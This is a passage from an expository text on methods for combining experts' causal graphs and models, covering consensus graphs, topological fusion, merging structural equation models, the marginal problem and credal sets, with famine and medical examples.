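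They test this on two applicants who differ only in gender. Alice's original model scores the woman at 4.72 and the man at 2.72, and Bob's scores them at 3.34 and 2.84. When the models use only the allowed variables, Alice's gives both applicants about 3.02 and Bob's gives both about 2.31. The method avoids asking either professor for probabilities based on a graph they reject. But the group ends up with a prediction and no complete causal model of its own that it could use to work out the effects of an intervention.

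## Finding one graph that represents several experts' graphs

The methods in the previous section combine experts' graphs by voting on arrows. Computer scientists have mostly started instead with what each expert's whole graph implies about independence, then looked for one graph that represents those judgments. They call the result a consensus graph, though they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

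### Three definitions of a consensus graph

Write I(G) for the set of independences that a graph G implies by d-separation, and let G₁ to Gₙ be the experts' graphs. There are three common targets:

- **Shared independences only.** Every independence in I(G) must also be in I(G₁), I(G₂) and so on, so the group never asserts an independence that some expert rejects. A complete graph, which links every pair of variables, always passes this test because it asserts nothing. The definition therefore adds that deleting any arrow must break the rule.
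- **At least c experts.** The graph should imply every independence that at least c of the n experts accept, and no others.
- **Minimum edit distance.** As in the distance-based rules of the previous section, the graph should differ as little as possible from the experts' graphs in total. Here a reversed arrow counts as one change.

Many graphs can meet the first definition. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) chooses the one that needs the fewest probabilities. The second definition comes from *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013).

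### A collider against a chain

Suppose two experts agree that drought raises food prices. Expert 1 thinks conflict raises them too, while Expert 2 thinks high prices lead to conflict:

- Expert 1: drought → prices ← conflict.
- Expert 2: drought → prices → conflict.

Expert 1 believes drought and conflict are independent until someone learns the price of food, while Expert 2 believes they are dependent until someone learns it. Because the experts share no independence, the first definition leads to the complete graph, which links drought directly to conflict even though both experts left that link out. A graph without that link would assert one of the two independences, which one of the experts would reject.

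Edit distance gives a different answer. The two experts' graphs differ by one reversed arrow, so either expert's own graph has a total distance of one to the two graphs, while the best complete graph has a total of three.

The second definition fails here if c is one, because the group must then accept that drought and conflict are independent both overall and given prices. Suppose prices are either high or low. The formula for the false link created by averaging then applies, with the two price levels in place of the two experts, so prices must be unrelated to drought or unrelated to conflict. Both experts reject both claims.

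A majority threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a third expert draws only drought → prices, and so accepts both independences, each independence gets two votes out of three. But all three experts connect prices with drought, and two connect prices with conflict. The majority's judgments therefore contradict one another, much as majority votes on arrows can form a loop.

Matzkevich and Abramson use many graphs instead of one. For each set of c experts and each possible order of the variables, they build a graph of independences those experts share. They prove that these graphs together capture exactly the independences that at least c experts accept. Ten variables have over 3.6 million possible orders, so they say the result has no practical value for large models.

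Minimizing total edit distance can select a graph that contradicts the independences on which the experts agree. In the earlier example, one expert's graph is the chain conflict → harvest → emigration and the other's is the reverse. Each chain has a total distance of two from the experts' graphs. The collider conflict → harvest ← emigration ties with them, since it differs from each chain by one reversed arrow. But both experts' graphs make conflict and emigration independent once the harvest is known and dependent when it is not, and the collider implies the opposite in both cases.

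### How fusion works

The standard way to build a graph that meets the first definition comes from Matzkevich and Abramson's *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (2013), first presented in 1992. In the general form that Peña gives it, it has three steps:

1. Choose one order for all the variables.
2. In each expert's graph, reverse every arrow that points backwards in that order. Before reversing A → B, add arrows to B from all of A's parents, and to A from all of B's other parents.
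3. Take the union of the rearranged graphs.

The second step uses Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause from its effect. That calculation depends on everything that influences either variable, so A and B must have the same parents. The arrows added to give them the same parents remove some independences but never create any.

In the food price example, Expert 1's graph already fits the order drought, conflict, prices. In Expert 2's graph, the arrow prices → conflict goes against that order. Drought is a parent of prices, so the method adds drought → conflict and then reverses prices → conflict. The union of the two graphs is then the complete graph. With the order drought, prices, conflict, the method changes Expert 1's graph instead, and the union is again complete.

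The order can matter a great deal. Suppose Expert 1 thinks drought, pests and conflict each cause famine, and Expert 2 draws only famine → conflict. If famine comes last, the method reverses Expert 2's arrow without adding any, and the fused graph is the same as Expert 1's. It requires 11 probabilities if each variable has two values. If conflict comes last, the method reverses Expert 1's arrow from conflict to famine and must add arrows from drought and pests to conflict. The fused graph then requires 14 probabilities and no longer represents the experts' shared judgment that drought and pests are independent of conflict.

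Even the best order can lose an independence that the experts agree on. Suppose Expert 1 holds drought → prices → conflict and leaves displacement unconnected, while Expert 2 holds drought → displacement → conflict and leaves prices unconnected. Both regard prices and displacement as unrelated, but they are related in the union because drought affects both. Reversing all four arrows gives another graph that meets the definition and needs the same nine numbers, the minimum here. The two graphs are not equivalent, because prices and displacement are independent given drought in the union but given conflict in the reversed graph. Peña proves with a different example that the best consensus graph need not be unique. An agency could break this tie on causal grounds, since conflict doesn't cause drought.

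### Why the best order is hard to find

Peña proves that, for a given order, the union is the smallest graph that meets the first definition, so the only difficulty is choosing the order.

Matzkevich and Abramson show that finding the fewest reversals, or the fewest added arrows, is NP-hard even with only two experts, which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively with size. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every loop in a graph, which was already known to be NP-hard. They show that reversing those arrows works as well as removing them. They then cut each arrow into three pieces, giving the middle piece to one expert and the outer two to the other. Neither expert's graph has a loop, but the union of the two graphs contains every loop in the original, so a method that fuses them with the fewest reversals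 would also solve the original problem.

Adding fewer arrows does not always preserve more independences. In one of Matzkevich and Abramson's examples, a reversal that adds one arrow destroys more independences than a reversal that adds two. Peña instead aims for the graph that requires the fewest probabilities. Finding it is NP-hard with three or more experts, and Peña leaves the case of two experts open.

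Peña also found a mistake in the procedures that Matzkevich and Abramson published for rearranging a single graph. In a five-variable example, the procedures link two variables that should stay unlinked. They build a starting order by repeatedly removing a variable that has no children left, and when several variables qualify, they remove any of them. Peña's version removes the one that comes latest in the target order. The corrected procedures provably give the right graph, and their running time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

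Matzkevich and Abramson required an order that fits at least one expert's graph. Peña drops this requirement, and in preliminary experiments the best order almost never fitted any of the original graphs. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the arrows causally. If an order doesn't fit an expert's graph, the fused graph reverses at least one of that expert's arrows, so the smallest fused graph will usually reverse at least one arrow in each expert's graph. Like the graph built for geometric pooling, it can be used to make forecasts but not to predict the effects of interventions.

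If the experts' graphs all fit one order of the variables, no arrow needs reversing and the union of the graphs is enough. According to Peña, José del Sagrado and Serafín Moral assumed such an order in 2003. They showed how to build a minimal graph for the independences that all the experts accept, and another for those that any expert accepts. They also allowed the experts' graphs to cover different variables.

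### Keeping the fused graph small

Fusion can turn simple graphs into one that is too dense to use. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which three graphs of treewidth 2 fuse into a complete graph of treewidth 5. Treewidth measures, roughly, how many variables a computer has to handle together when it calculates with the model. The paper proposes deleting arrows from the fused graph until its treewidth falls below a chosen limit, while staying as close as possible to the full fusion. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate solutions, searches for the best deletions. With a limit of 3, the example yields a graph that resembles the full fusion but is much easier to calculate with.

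*Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2026) presents a method that removes arrows before fusing the graphs. The method minimises the fused graph's average distance to the original graphs, instead of its distance to their full fusion, so that one contributor's mistakes have less influence.

Both methods give up the guarantee that made fusion attractive, that the group asserts no independence an expert rejects. By definition, removing any arrow from a minimal fused graph breaks that guarantee. Both methods also measure the distance between graphs after joining the parents of each common effect and ignoring the arrows' directions. This erases the only independence in Expert 1's account of food prices, so the distance between that collider and the complete graph is zero.

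### Averaging graphs from algorithms

Several 2026 papers combine graphs that causal discovery algorithms, rather than experts, have estimated from data. These graphs also differ from one another.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, weight each graph by how well it predicts data held back from fitting, averaged over repeated random splits. They keep an arrow if the graphs containing it have enough combined weight. The threshold must be high enough to exclude loops, as in supermajority voting. They prove that the averaged model's expected prediction error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most a small penalty that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. In simulations and on a protein-signalling dataset, the method matched or beat the best of nine or ten algorithms. An agency with good data could weight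 its experts' graphs this way, but an expert whose graph predicted badly would have almost no influence.

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, use an expert to settle disagreements among eight algorithms. If most of the algorithms find a link between two variables, the method accepts it. If only some do, the expert decides whether the link exists. The expert also decides a link's direction unless more than 90% of the algorithms that found the link agree on it. The expert answers at most two questions per variable, after which the majority of the algorithms decides.

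They tested this on seven networks with 8 to 109 variables. A simulated expert correctly answered 70% of questions about whether a link exists and 90% of questions about its direction, roughly the accuracy language models achieved on some of the networks. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) with recall (the share of real links found). On clean data, the method had a significantly better F1 than each single algorithm in 69% to 96% of the settings. In 57% of the settings, it also beat the best algorithm for that setting, which no user could know in advance.

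Asking more questions helped only up to a point. Going from one question for every four variables to two per variable raised recall from 0.40 to 0.56 but lowered precision from 0.84 to 0.66. With unlimited questions, F1 was slightly lower, at 0.56 instead of 0.57. Precision fell partly because Tench and Demeester count "yes" as the correct answer when one variable affects another only indirectly, so a correct answer can add a false direct link to the graph.

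### A language model as referee

*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score the algorithms. The method runs six algorithms on many resamples of the data and records how often each one finds a given link. It then combines these frequencies by linear pooling, with equal weights at first. If the result is close to the threshold for acceptance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives each algorithm a score from 0 to 10 for that link, and the scores become the new weights. The method first determines which variables are linked, then identifies the colliders, and then directs the remaining links.

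The table gives the error on five of the eight datasets. An error of zero means the graph is perfect. The last column gives the error when GPT-5.5 drew the whole graph itself.

| Dataset | Best single algorithm | Equal weights | GPT-5.5 sets weights | GPT-5.5 draws graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.139 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Asia | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| Child | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.665 |
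| Sachs | 0.309 | 0.456 | 0.169 | 0.441 |
| Sangiovese | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.373 | 0.471 |

Reweighting beat equal weights on all eight datasets, though on Sangiovese one of the six algorithms did better alone. The perfect score on Asia, a small network about diagnosing chest disease, is suspicious because the network appears throughout the literature, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 had memorised it. They argue that using the model only to set weights reduces this risk, but some risk remains because GPT-5.5 is given the variables' names and each algorithm's position on the disputed link. If it had memorised the network, it could give the highest weights to the algorithms that were right.

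### Twenty people and the Asia network

In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), twenty participants read descriptions of the Asia network's eight variables, without seeing the true graph, and scored the causal relations between pairs. Some participants were confident in almost all their answers, while others' confidence varied widely from question to question. Nearly everyone gave similar scores on some questions, but not on others. The paper's chart of the answers shows only the size of each score, not its sign, which gives the causal direction. It therefore shows how sure participants were, but not whether they agreed about which variable was the cause.

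Lin and colleagues describe two ways to combine such answers. Expert-level aggregation estimates a graph for each person and then combines the graphs, as fusion does. Query-level aggregation treats each answer as noisy evidence about one true graph, affected by the difficulty of the question and the skill of the person. This makes better use of people who know only fragments, but it needs more computation. Because it doesn't estimate individual graphs, it also leaves no record of what any one person believes about the whole system.

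They also raise a problem for every method in this section. One of their imagined experts, a lung specialist, knows nothing about the effects of travel and so leaves out the arrow from visiting Asia to tuberculosis. In the graph, this looks the same as a judgment that travel is irrelevant, so fusion would treat it as an independence the specialist accepts. Anyone collecting graphs for fusion should therefore ask whether each missing arrow means that the expert believes there is no effect or doesn't know.

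### Accuracy and faithfulness

The scores in these algorithm studies measure how close a graph is to a known graph, which is a poor measure of how faithfully it represents the experts. Suppose all 20 participants had overlooked the link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis. A faithful consensus graph would omit the link and score worse than one that included it, even though including it would attribute to the group a belief that no member held. Similarly, if Expert 1 is right about food prices, Expert 1's graph is perfectly accurate, although it implies an independence that Expert 2 rejects. The complete graph contradicts neither expert but contains a false link.

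Accuracy is indirect evidence of faithfulness when the contributors are usually right and make their mistakes independently. What they agree on is then probably true, so a method that discarded it would tend to score badly. Tench and Demeester point out that their algorithms don't make independent mistakes, because the algorithms all learn from the same data. Experts who trained on the same textbooks may not make independent mistakes either.

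One can measure how faithful a combined graph is to the experts' graphs without knowing the true graph, by counting how many of the experts' shared independences it keeps and how many of its independences at least one expert rejects. An aid agency could do this for its famine models, where the true graph is unknown.

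## Combining causal models that use different variables

A missing arrow is harder to interpret when the experts use different variables, because whether two variables look independent or directly linked depends on what else is in the model.

Suppose drought causes both failed harvests and dry wells, and each of these drives people from their homes. Expert 1 models drought, the harvest and the wells, with arrows from drought to the other two. Expert 2 models the harvest, the wells and displacement, but not drought. Droughts happen half the time. The harvest and the wells each have an 80% chance of failing in a drought and a 20% chance otherwise.

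Expert 1 treats the harvest and the wells as independent given drought. Expert 2 leaves drought out, and without it a failed harvest raises the chance of dry wells from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Expert 2 can represent this dependence only by drawing an arrow between the harvest and the wells. The graphs therefore differ even if the experts agree on every probability. The arrow doesn't make forecasts less accurate, but it would mislead an agency that hoped to refill the wells by saving the harvest.

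Leaving out an intermediate step is less of a problem. If Expert 1 thinks conflict causes famine by blocking food deliveries, and Expert 2 draws an arrow straight from conflict to famine, they agree, and Expert 1 has given more detail. Alrajeh and colleagues built their method for merging models around cases like this.

### Using the more detailed model

Their models consist of structural equations, each giving one variable's value as a function of its direct causes. Expert 1's equations might be "deliveries stop if there is conflict" and "famine occurs if deliveries stop". The only randomness is in outside factors, whose values the equations do not determine. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value.

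Expert 1's model dominates Expert 2's with respect to famine if it meets three conditions:

1. Trace the arrows back from famine in Expert 1's graph, stopping on each path at the first variable that Expert 2 also uses. These variables must be exactly the direct causes of famine in Expert 2's graph.
2. In Expert 1's graph, every path from an outside factor to famine goes through one of those direct causes.
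3. If someone fixed all the other variables that the models share, both models would give the same answer about famine, whatever the outside factors were.

Expert 1's account of deliveries passes. It would fail the second condition if Expert 1 added that fuel shortages also stop deliveries, since a shortage could then cause famine without any conflict. Alrajeh and colleagues allow a looser version, in which the models have to agree only when outside factors that appear in just one of them are at their usual values. If fuel is normally plentiful where Expert 2 works, Expert 2 would never have noticed the effect of a shortage.

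Two models are fully compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them dominates the other. The dominant model can differ from variable to variable. The merged model contains all the variables from both. Each shared variable's equation comes from the model that dominates for that variable, and every other variable's equation comes from the only model that includes it.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged graph has no loops and that the merged model keeps each expert's conclusions. Any claim that uses only one expert's variables, including a claim about an intervention, is true in the merged model exactly when it is true in that expert's model, as long as the unshared outside factors have their usual values. The agency can also ask new questions, such as what would happen if it acted simultaneously on a variable that only Expert 1 included and one that only Expert 2 included.

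Alrajeh and colleagues take one example from research on domestic violence by Sampson, Winship and Knight. In one expert's model, arrest policy affects the amount of violence, violence affects whether victims call the police, and calls affect whether the police make an arrest. In the other's, violence affects arrests directly, and arrests affect repeat violence through legal penalties and informal social sanctions. The first model dominates for arrests because it adds the victim's call. The merged graph therefore runs from arrest policy through violence, calls and arrests to repeat violence. Sampson and colleagues had already joined the graphs this way without a formal theory. They gave no equations, so Alrajeh and colleagues have to assume that the models meet the conditions on outside factors and equations.

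The method doesn't help with the panel on which arrow-by-arrow voting failed. The three experts agreed that conflict causes famine, but one said it does so through blocked deliveries, another through high prices and the third through displacement. Each expert's direct cause of famine is missing from the other two models, so no model dominates another.

### Radicalisation in two prison systems

Alrajeh and colleagues also built two models from Useem and Clayton's account of radicalisation in US prisons. One describes a prison in Pennsylvania and the other the Texas prison system. In both, radicalisation results from the same three conditions, but the causes of those conditions differ between the models.

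| Condition | Causes in the Pennsylvania model | Causes in the Texas model |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder | Corrupt staff, lax management, prisoners moving about freely | Rapid growth in inmate numbers, inmates helping to keep order, deprivation |
| Weak boundary with radical communities outside | Religious leaders working freely, inmates showing membership of a community (for example through street clothing) | Inmates showing membership of a community |
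| Missionary leaders among the inmates | Segregation as a punishment, religious leaders working freely | Segregation as a punishment |

For the boundary and missionary leaders, the Pennsylvania model includes the Texas model's cause and adds another, so it dominates if the added factors have their usual values in Texas. For disorder, the models share no causes, so neither dominates. The models are therefore not fully compatible, but the experts may not disagree, because each may have described the causes that mattered in one place.

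A weaker definition, partial compatibility, still lets the models merge and gives disorder all six causes. The equation for disorder is difficult to define because the experts' models only show how one set of causes works while the other set stays at its usual values. They don't show what happens in a prison with both corrupt staff and a sudden rise in inmate numbers. Alrajeh and colleagues leave the equation undefined for such cases and count a claim as true only if it holds for every way of filling in the missing values.

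Their other solution is to decompose each model into parts, ordered so that no arrow runs from a later part to an earlier one. Here there are four parts, one for each condition and one for radicalisation. The two parts about the boundary are fully compatible, so a policymaker can merge them and set aside the dispute about disorder. If radicalisation requires all three conditions, restricting street clothing or the activities of religious leaders could prevent it in both places. But for Texas, this conclusion depends entirely on evidence from Pennsylvania, because the Texas model includes neither factor.

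Decomposition also lets investigators reuse their work. Alrajeh and colleagues compare the cases of two children who died after abuse in the UK, Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly (Baby P). The full models of the two cases differ, but the parts for the police, the courts, the medical system and the family are the same. If the same part fails in several cases, that is a reason to reform it first.

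### Does merging escape the impossibility theorem?

Alrajeh and colleagues say their method can be viewed as meeting every condition in the impossibility theorem of Bradley and colleagues except neutrality. Neutrality is the part of unbiasedness that requires a rule to treat including an arrow the same way as omitting one.

This claim is doubtful. The theorem concerns experts who all use the same variables, so there are no unshared intermediate steps, and the first condition for dominance requires both experts to give every variable the same direct causes. Two models are then compatible only if their graphs are identical, even under the weaker definition. The method produces no merged graph when experts disagree, so it lacks a universal domain. It is also formally a dictatorship, since any merged graph is the same as Expert 1's, though this is harmless because the graph is also the same as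 everyone else's. The method therefore avoids the theorem by not combining the graphs of experts who disagree, which is the problem the theorem addresses. It does add a way to combine models with different variables, which Bradley and colleagues don't attempt.

When experts disagree, Alrajeh and colleagues assign a probability to each possible merged model instead of producing a single graph. The policymaker first states how likely each expert is to be right, treating the experts as independent. She then discards the combinations in which experts with incompatible models are right together, along with the case in which no expert is right, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

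They illustrate this with two of the original famine experts and a newcomer. Expert 1 thinks conflict causes famine directly, and Expert 2 thinks it does so only through the harvest. The newcomer agrees with Expert 1 and adds that government corruption leads to conflict. The policymaker's confidence in them is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

| Who is right | Before rescaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
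| Only Expert 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only Expert 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only the newcomer | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Expert 1 and the newcomer | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

Corruption affects famine in the last two cases, which have a combined probability of about 54%. The third case is odd, however, because the newcomer's model contains everything in Expert 1's. If the newcomer is right, Expert 1 can be wrong only by omission. If the policymaker removed that case, the probability that corruption matters would fall to 41%. Merging is possible exactly when experts' models overlap, and that overlap makes it risky to assume that the experts are right or wrong independently.

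### Asking what each expert considered

Alrajeh and colleagues treat a missing arrow as a judgment that there is no direct effect. But the expert may never have considered the question, like the lung specialist who overlooked travel to Asia. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, distinguish these cases by adding a focus function to the model. For each variable, it lists all the variables the expert considered as possible causes, including those the expert rejected.

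In their main example, a scientist wants to know when a chemical reaction occurs. It depends on the amounts of two reactants, A and B, which in turn depend on the amounts of their ingredients. One expert studies the reaction and the other studies how B forms:

- Expert 1 thinks the amount of B equals the amount of its ingredient. The reaction occurs if A + B is at least 9 when the temperature is freezing, 5 when it is cool, or 4 when it is hot.
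- Expert 2 thinks freezing adds 2 units to the amount of B. The reaction occurs if A + B is at least 5.

Expert 1 never considered whether temperature affects B, and Expert 2 never considered whether it affects the reaction itself. The earlier method rejects this pair of models because they use the same variables, but temperature is a direct cause of the reaction only in Expert 1's model and of B only in Expert 2's.

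Friedenberg and Halpern replace dominance with a relation they call "can explain". Expert 1's model can explain Expert 2's with respect to a variable if three conditions hold. Both models allow the variable the same values. Expert 1 considered every possible cause that Expert 2 considered. For any fixed values of those causes, any result that Expert 2's model gives is also possible in Expert 1's model under some setting of the outside factors.

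Expert 1 can explain Expert 2's results about the reaction by assuming that the temperature was always cool, which makes the threshold 5. Expert 2 can explain Expert 1's results about B by assuming that the temperature was never freezing. The merged model therefore uses Expert 1's equation for the reaction and Expert 2's equation for B.

Merging can reverse the advice an expert would have given alone. Suppose there are 2 units of each ingredient. In Expert 2's model, freezing raises A + B from 4 to 6, so the reaction occurs only in freezing conditions. In the merged model, 6 units are not enough when it is freezing and 4 are not enough when it is cool, so the reaction occurs only when it is hot. The earlier method guaranteed that each expert's conclusions would survive merging, but here some of them should not, because Expert 2 had overlooked something.

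Merging models that use different variables can fail in new ways. Suppose Expert 1 thinks poor harvests cause migration and conflict causes high prices, while Expert 2 thinks migration causes conflict and high prices cause poor harvests, because farmers can't afford seed. If each expert considered only these causes, the models pass the test for every variable, but the merged model contains a loop. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest first overlaying the graphs to check for loops, since the merged model can't contain one if the overlay doesn't.

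Merging can also favor a model that is flexible enough to explain any result. Suppose Expert 2 thinks a quantity is the sum of three causes, while Expert 1 considered all three and concluded that the quantity depends only on some other factor, D. Expert 1 can explain any result by supposing that D had the right value, so the merged model would drop Expert 2's three causes. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore count how many different settings of the outside factors an explanation needs, and reduce the probability of mergers that need many. In one of their examples, a merger that would have a probability of 47% without a penalty gets 28% if the policymaker divides by the count, and less than 10% if the penalty is exponential. They leave the choice of penalty to the policymaker.

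### Beliefs that fit in pairs but not together

Probabilities add a further obstacle to combining models. Suppose three experts each study rainfall in two of three valleys, A, B and C. Expert 1 says that exactly one of A and B has good rain each year. Expert 2 says the same about B and C, and Expert 3 about A and C. All three say that each valley they study has good rain half the time, so any two experts agree about the valley they share.

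But each variable has only two possible values, so if A and C both always differ from B, they must always equal each other. Therefore, no joint distribution fits all three experts' beliefs.

Weaker claims can also conflict. In any year, at most two of the three pairs of valleys can differ, so the probabilities that each pair differs can't add up to more than 2. If each expert puts the probability for their own pair at 70%, the total is 2.1, so their beliefs are inconsistent. An agency that only checked whether its experts agreed on shared variables would miss this inconsistency.

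Statisticians call this the marginal problem: given distributions over overlapping sets of variables, does a joint distribution exist that fits them all, and is it the only one? With just two experts who agree on the probabilities of everything they share, one always exists. If one models X and Z and the other models Y and Z, the agency can use

Pr(X, Y, Z) = Pr(X, Z) × Pr(Y, Z) ÷ Pr(Z),

wherever Pr(Z) isn't zero. This makes X and Y independent given Z, which neither expert has claimed. Usually many other joint distributions fit just as well, so the agency would be adding an independence that nobody believes in, for convenience.

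Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, ask the same question about structural equations. They show that adding data on a second set of variables can rule out a causal model that no amount of data on the original variables could.

In one of their examples, put in medical terms, a large randomised trial finds that half the patients who take a drug recover, as do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may affect everyone, curing the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harming the half who would have recovered. No trial that records only who took the drug and who recovered can distinguish these two possibilities.

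Now suppose a separate study shows that half of all patients recover, and that nobody recovers without a certain gene, which 60% of patients have. Although no study has recorded the drug and the gene together, if the gene is independent of who gets the drug, the drug can't affect everyone, because it makes no difference to the 40% without the gene. With or without the drug, 50% of all patients recover and 10% have the gene but don't recover. The drug can therefore cure at most 10% of patients and harm at most 10%, so it affects at most 20%.

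In simulations with two causes and one effect, all binary, combining the studies narrowed the set of possible models in at least 30% of cases, sometimes by more than half. But Gresele and colleagues prove that, in this setting, combining studies can never rule out the models in which the causes matter least. They assume the causal graph is already known.

### Listing every graph that fits

When the graph is unknown, one can search for all the graphs that fit the available datasets. Bang and Didelez (2025) describe the main method, Integrating Overlapping Datasets (IOD), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*. Tillman and Spirtes published IOD in 2011, and it developed from an earlier algorithm, Integrating Overlapping Networks (ION).

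IOD first tests which variables are independent within each dataset. It then returns every graph over all the variables that would produce exactly those independences in each dataset, allowing for hidden common causes. Each graph represents a class of models with the same independences. If the test results are all correct and a single causal structure lies behind all the datasets, one of the graphs is guaranteed to represent the true class. The assumption of a single causal structure would be hard to defend for prisons in Pennsylvania and Texas.

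Bang and Didelez work through a case with the same structure as the drought example. In that example's terms, one dataset covers drought, the harvest and the wells, and the other covers the harvest, the wells and displacement. The harvest and the wells are independent given drought in the first dataset, and the second has no independences. IOD examines 73 graphs and returns eight. Neither dataset covers both drought and displacement, so we can't directly test whether drought also displaces people by some other route.

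Bang and Didelez contributed a version that uses time order. If displacement comes after all the other variables, it can't cause them, and the algorithm can ignore it when testing whether those variables are directly linked. This version examines only 18 graphs and returns the same eight. If the datasets overlap differently, so that the harvest and the wells never appear together, knowing the time order also reduces the number of graphs returned, because it settles some questions that the data leave open. Agreement on time order was also useful in voting, where it prevented loops. Bang and Didelez suggest that their method could also combine graphs from several experts, or from experts and data, but they leave this for future research.

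In *I-CAM-UV*, Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026) aim for complete graphs with every arrow directed. Their method first runs an algorithm on each dataset to find causal links and flag pairs of variables whose relation is obscured by something unmeasured. It then lists the complete graphs that best account for the flags.

Combining causal models can reveal links between variables that no dataset includes together. Suppose one dataset covers conflict and famine, and another shows that high prices cause famine. If the algorithm flags the relation between conflict and famine, and prices are the only variable missing from the first dataset that could be responsible, then conflict and prices must be linked. The inference fails if something that neither dataset covers is responsible.

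Suzuki and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with ten variables, which they split into two or three overlapping parts. It found more of the true links than any of the four alternatives, both for pairs of variables that appeared together in some part and for pairs that never did. But it also produced more false links than overlaying the graphs from the separate parts, and the overall F1 score was almost the same. The number of graphs it returned ranged from a few to far too many to check. Since most of the graphs for a given problem were about equally accurate, they suggest examining a random sample.

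## Keeping rival models apart as a set of probabilities

An agency with several models can keep them all and check what each implies before it acts, rather than picking one or blending them. With probabilities, this means using a credal set, which is a set of distributions used in place of a single one. The simplest credal set for a panel contains only the experts' own distributions. For the pessimist and the optimist, the lower probability of drought is then 10% and the upper is 90%.

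Keeping a set of probabilities suits causal models, because each distribution can stay attached to its own graph. The agency can still use each famine expert's model to predict what would happen if it guaranteed a normal harvest. It often can't do this with the networks that come from geometric pooling or fusion.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana reject the assumption, made in most work on pooling, that a group's opinion must be a single distribution. They build on the philosopher Isaac Levi's account of consensus, which distinguishes the agreement people reach by investigating a question from the common ground they need before they start. People who disagree about a fact can find common ground by suspending judgment on it. If they disagree about probabilities, they can do the equivalent by treating every member's distribution as permissible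 for now. Averaging the distributions doesn't suspend judgment, since the result is usually a new opinion that no member held and no new evidence supports. Levi compared adopting such an average to settling a conflict by voting or bargaining.

### The dispute over convexity

Many theories, including Levi's, require a credal set to be convex, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. This requirement brings back the false link between drought and instability. The midpoint between the pessimist and the optimist is their equal-weight linear pool, which gives a 41% chance of both disasters instead of the 25% that independence would give. The other averages between them also link the two disasters, so a convex set that includes both experts' distributions includes infinitely many that contradict their shared judgment that drought and instability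 are independent.

Levi defended convexity by arguing that weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". A group that is suspending judgment shouldn't rule out possible compromises in advance. Convex sets are also easier to calculate with, because a computer often needs to check only their corners.

On another view, a credal set is used only to determine which bets to accept, and its convexity makes no difference. A bet is acceptable if it has no expected loss under any distribution in the set. If a bet has no expected loss under either expert's distribution, it has none under any average of the two. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, conclude that a set and its convex version are usually indistinguishable in behaviour.

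Opponents of convexity reply that the added averages can change which options look reasonable. Kyburg and Pittarelli argue in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), first published in 1992, that independence judgments often rest on reliable causal knowledge and that large models need them. They add that convexity can make people needlessly indecisive.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give a medical example in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 if the patient has one, and Treatment 2 has the reverse values. Expert 1 puts the chance of an allergy at 40% and the chance of sunshine at 20%, while Expert 2 puts them at 60% and 80%. Both consider the allergy and the weather independent. A third option is to give Treatment 2 if it is sunny and Treatment 1 if it is cloudy, with 0.01 deducted from the value in either case.

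| Plan | Expected value, Expert 1 | Expected value, Expert 2 | Expected value, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Seidenfeld and colleagues allow an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains just the two experts' distributions, this rules out paying to let the weather decide. If the set is convex, it also includes the midpoint of the two distributions, under which paying to let the weather decide is best.

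The weather plan is less foolish than it sounds, because it is worth 0.55 whichever expert is right, while either treatment might be worth only 0.40. It does well because sunshine is evidence for Expert 2, who also thinks the allergy is more likely. If being right about the weather were no sign of being right about allergies, a doctor who trusted the experts equally would value the weather plan at 0.49 and either treatment at 0.50. That is the natural assumption about medical experts, so the example is a good objection to requiring convexity in every case, but it doesn't show that a credal set should never include averages.

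The example also depends on the doctor choosing the whole plan in advance. If the doctor could pay to see the weather first and choose a treatment afterwards, the rules that Seidenfeld and colleagues endorse for sequential decisions would forbid paying, whether or not the set was convex.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had raised a different objection in 1989. When two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, any real compromise between them overrides some preference they share. Levi replied that groups need not respect every shared preference. In the case of the duel, both men prefer to fight only because each expects to win, which gives Levi's reply some support.

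### Four meanings of independence

With a single distribution, the product rule for independence is equivalent to saying that news of one event leaves the probability of the other unchanged, provided neither event is certain or impossible. With a credal set, these ideas come apart:

- **Complete independence:** every distribution in the set makes the two events independent.
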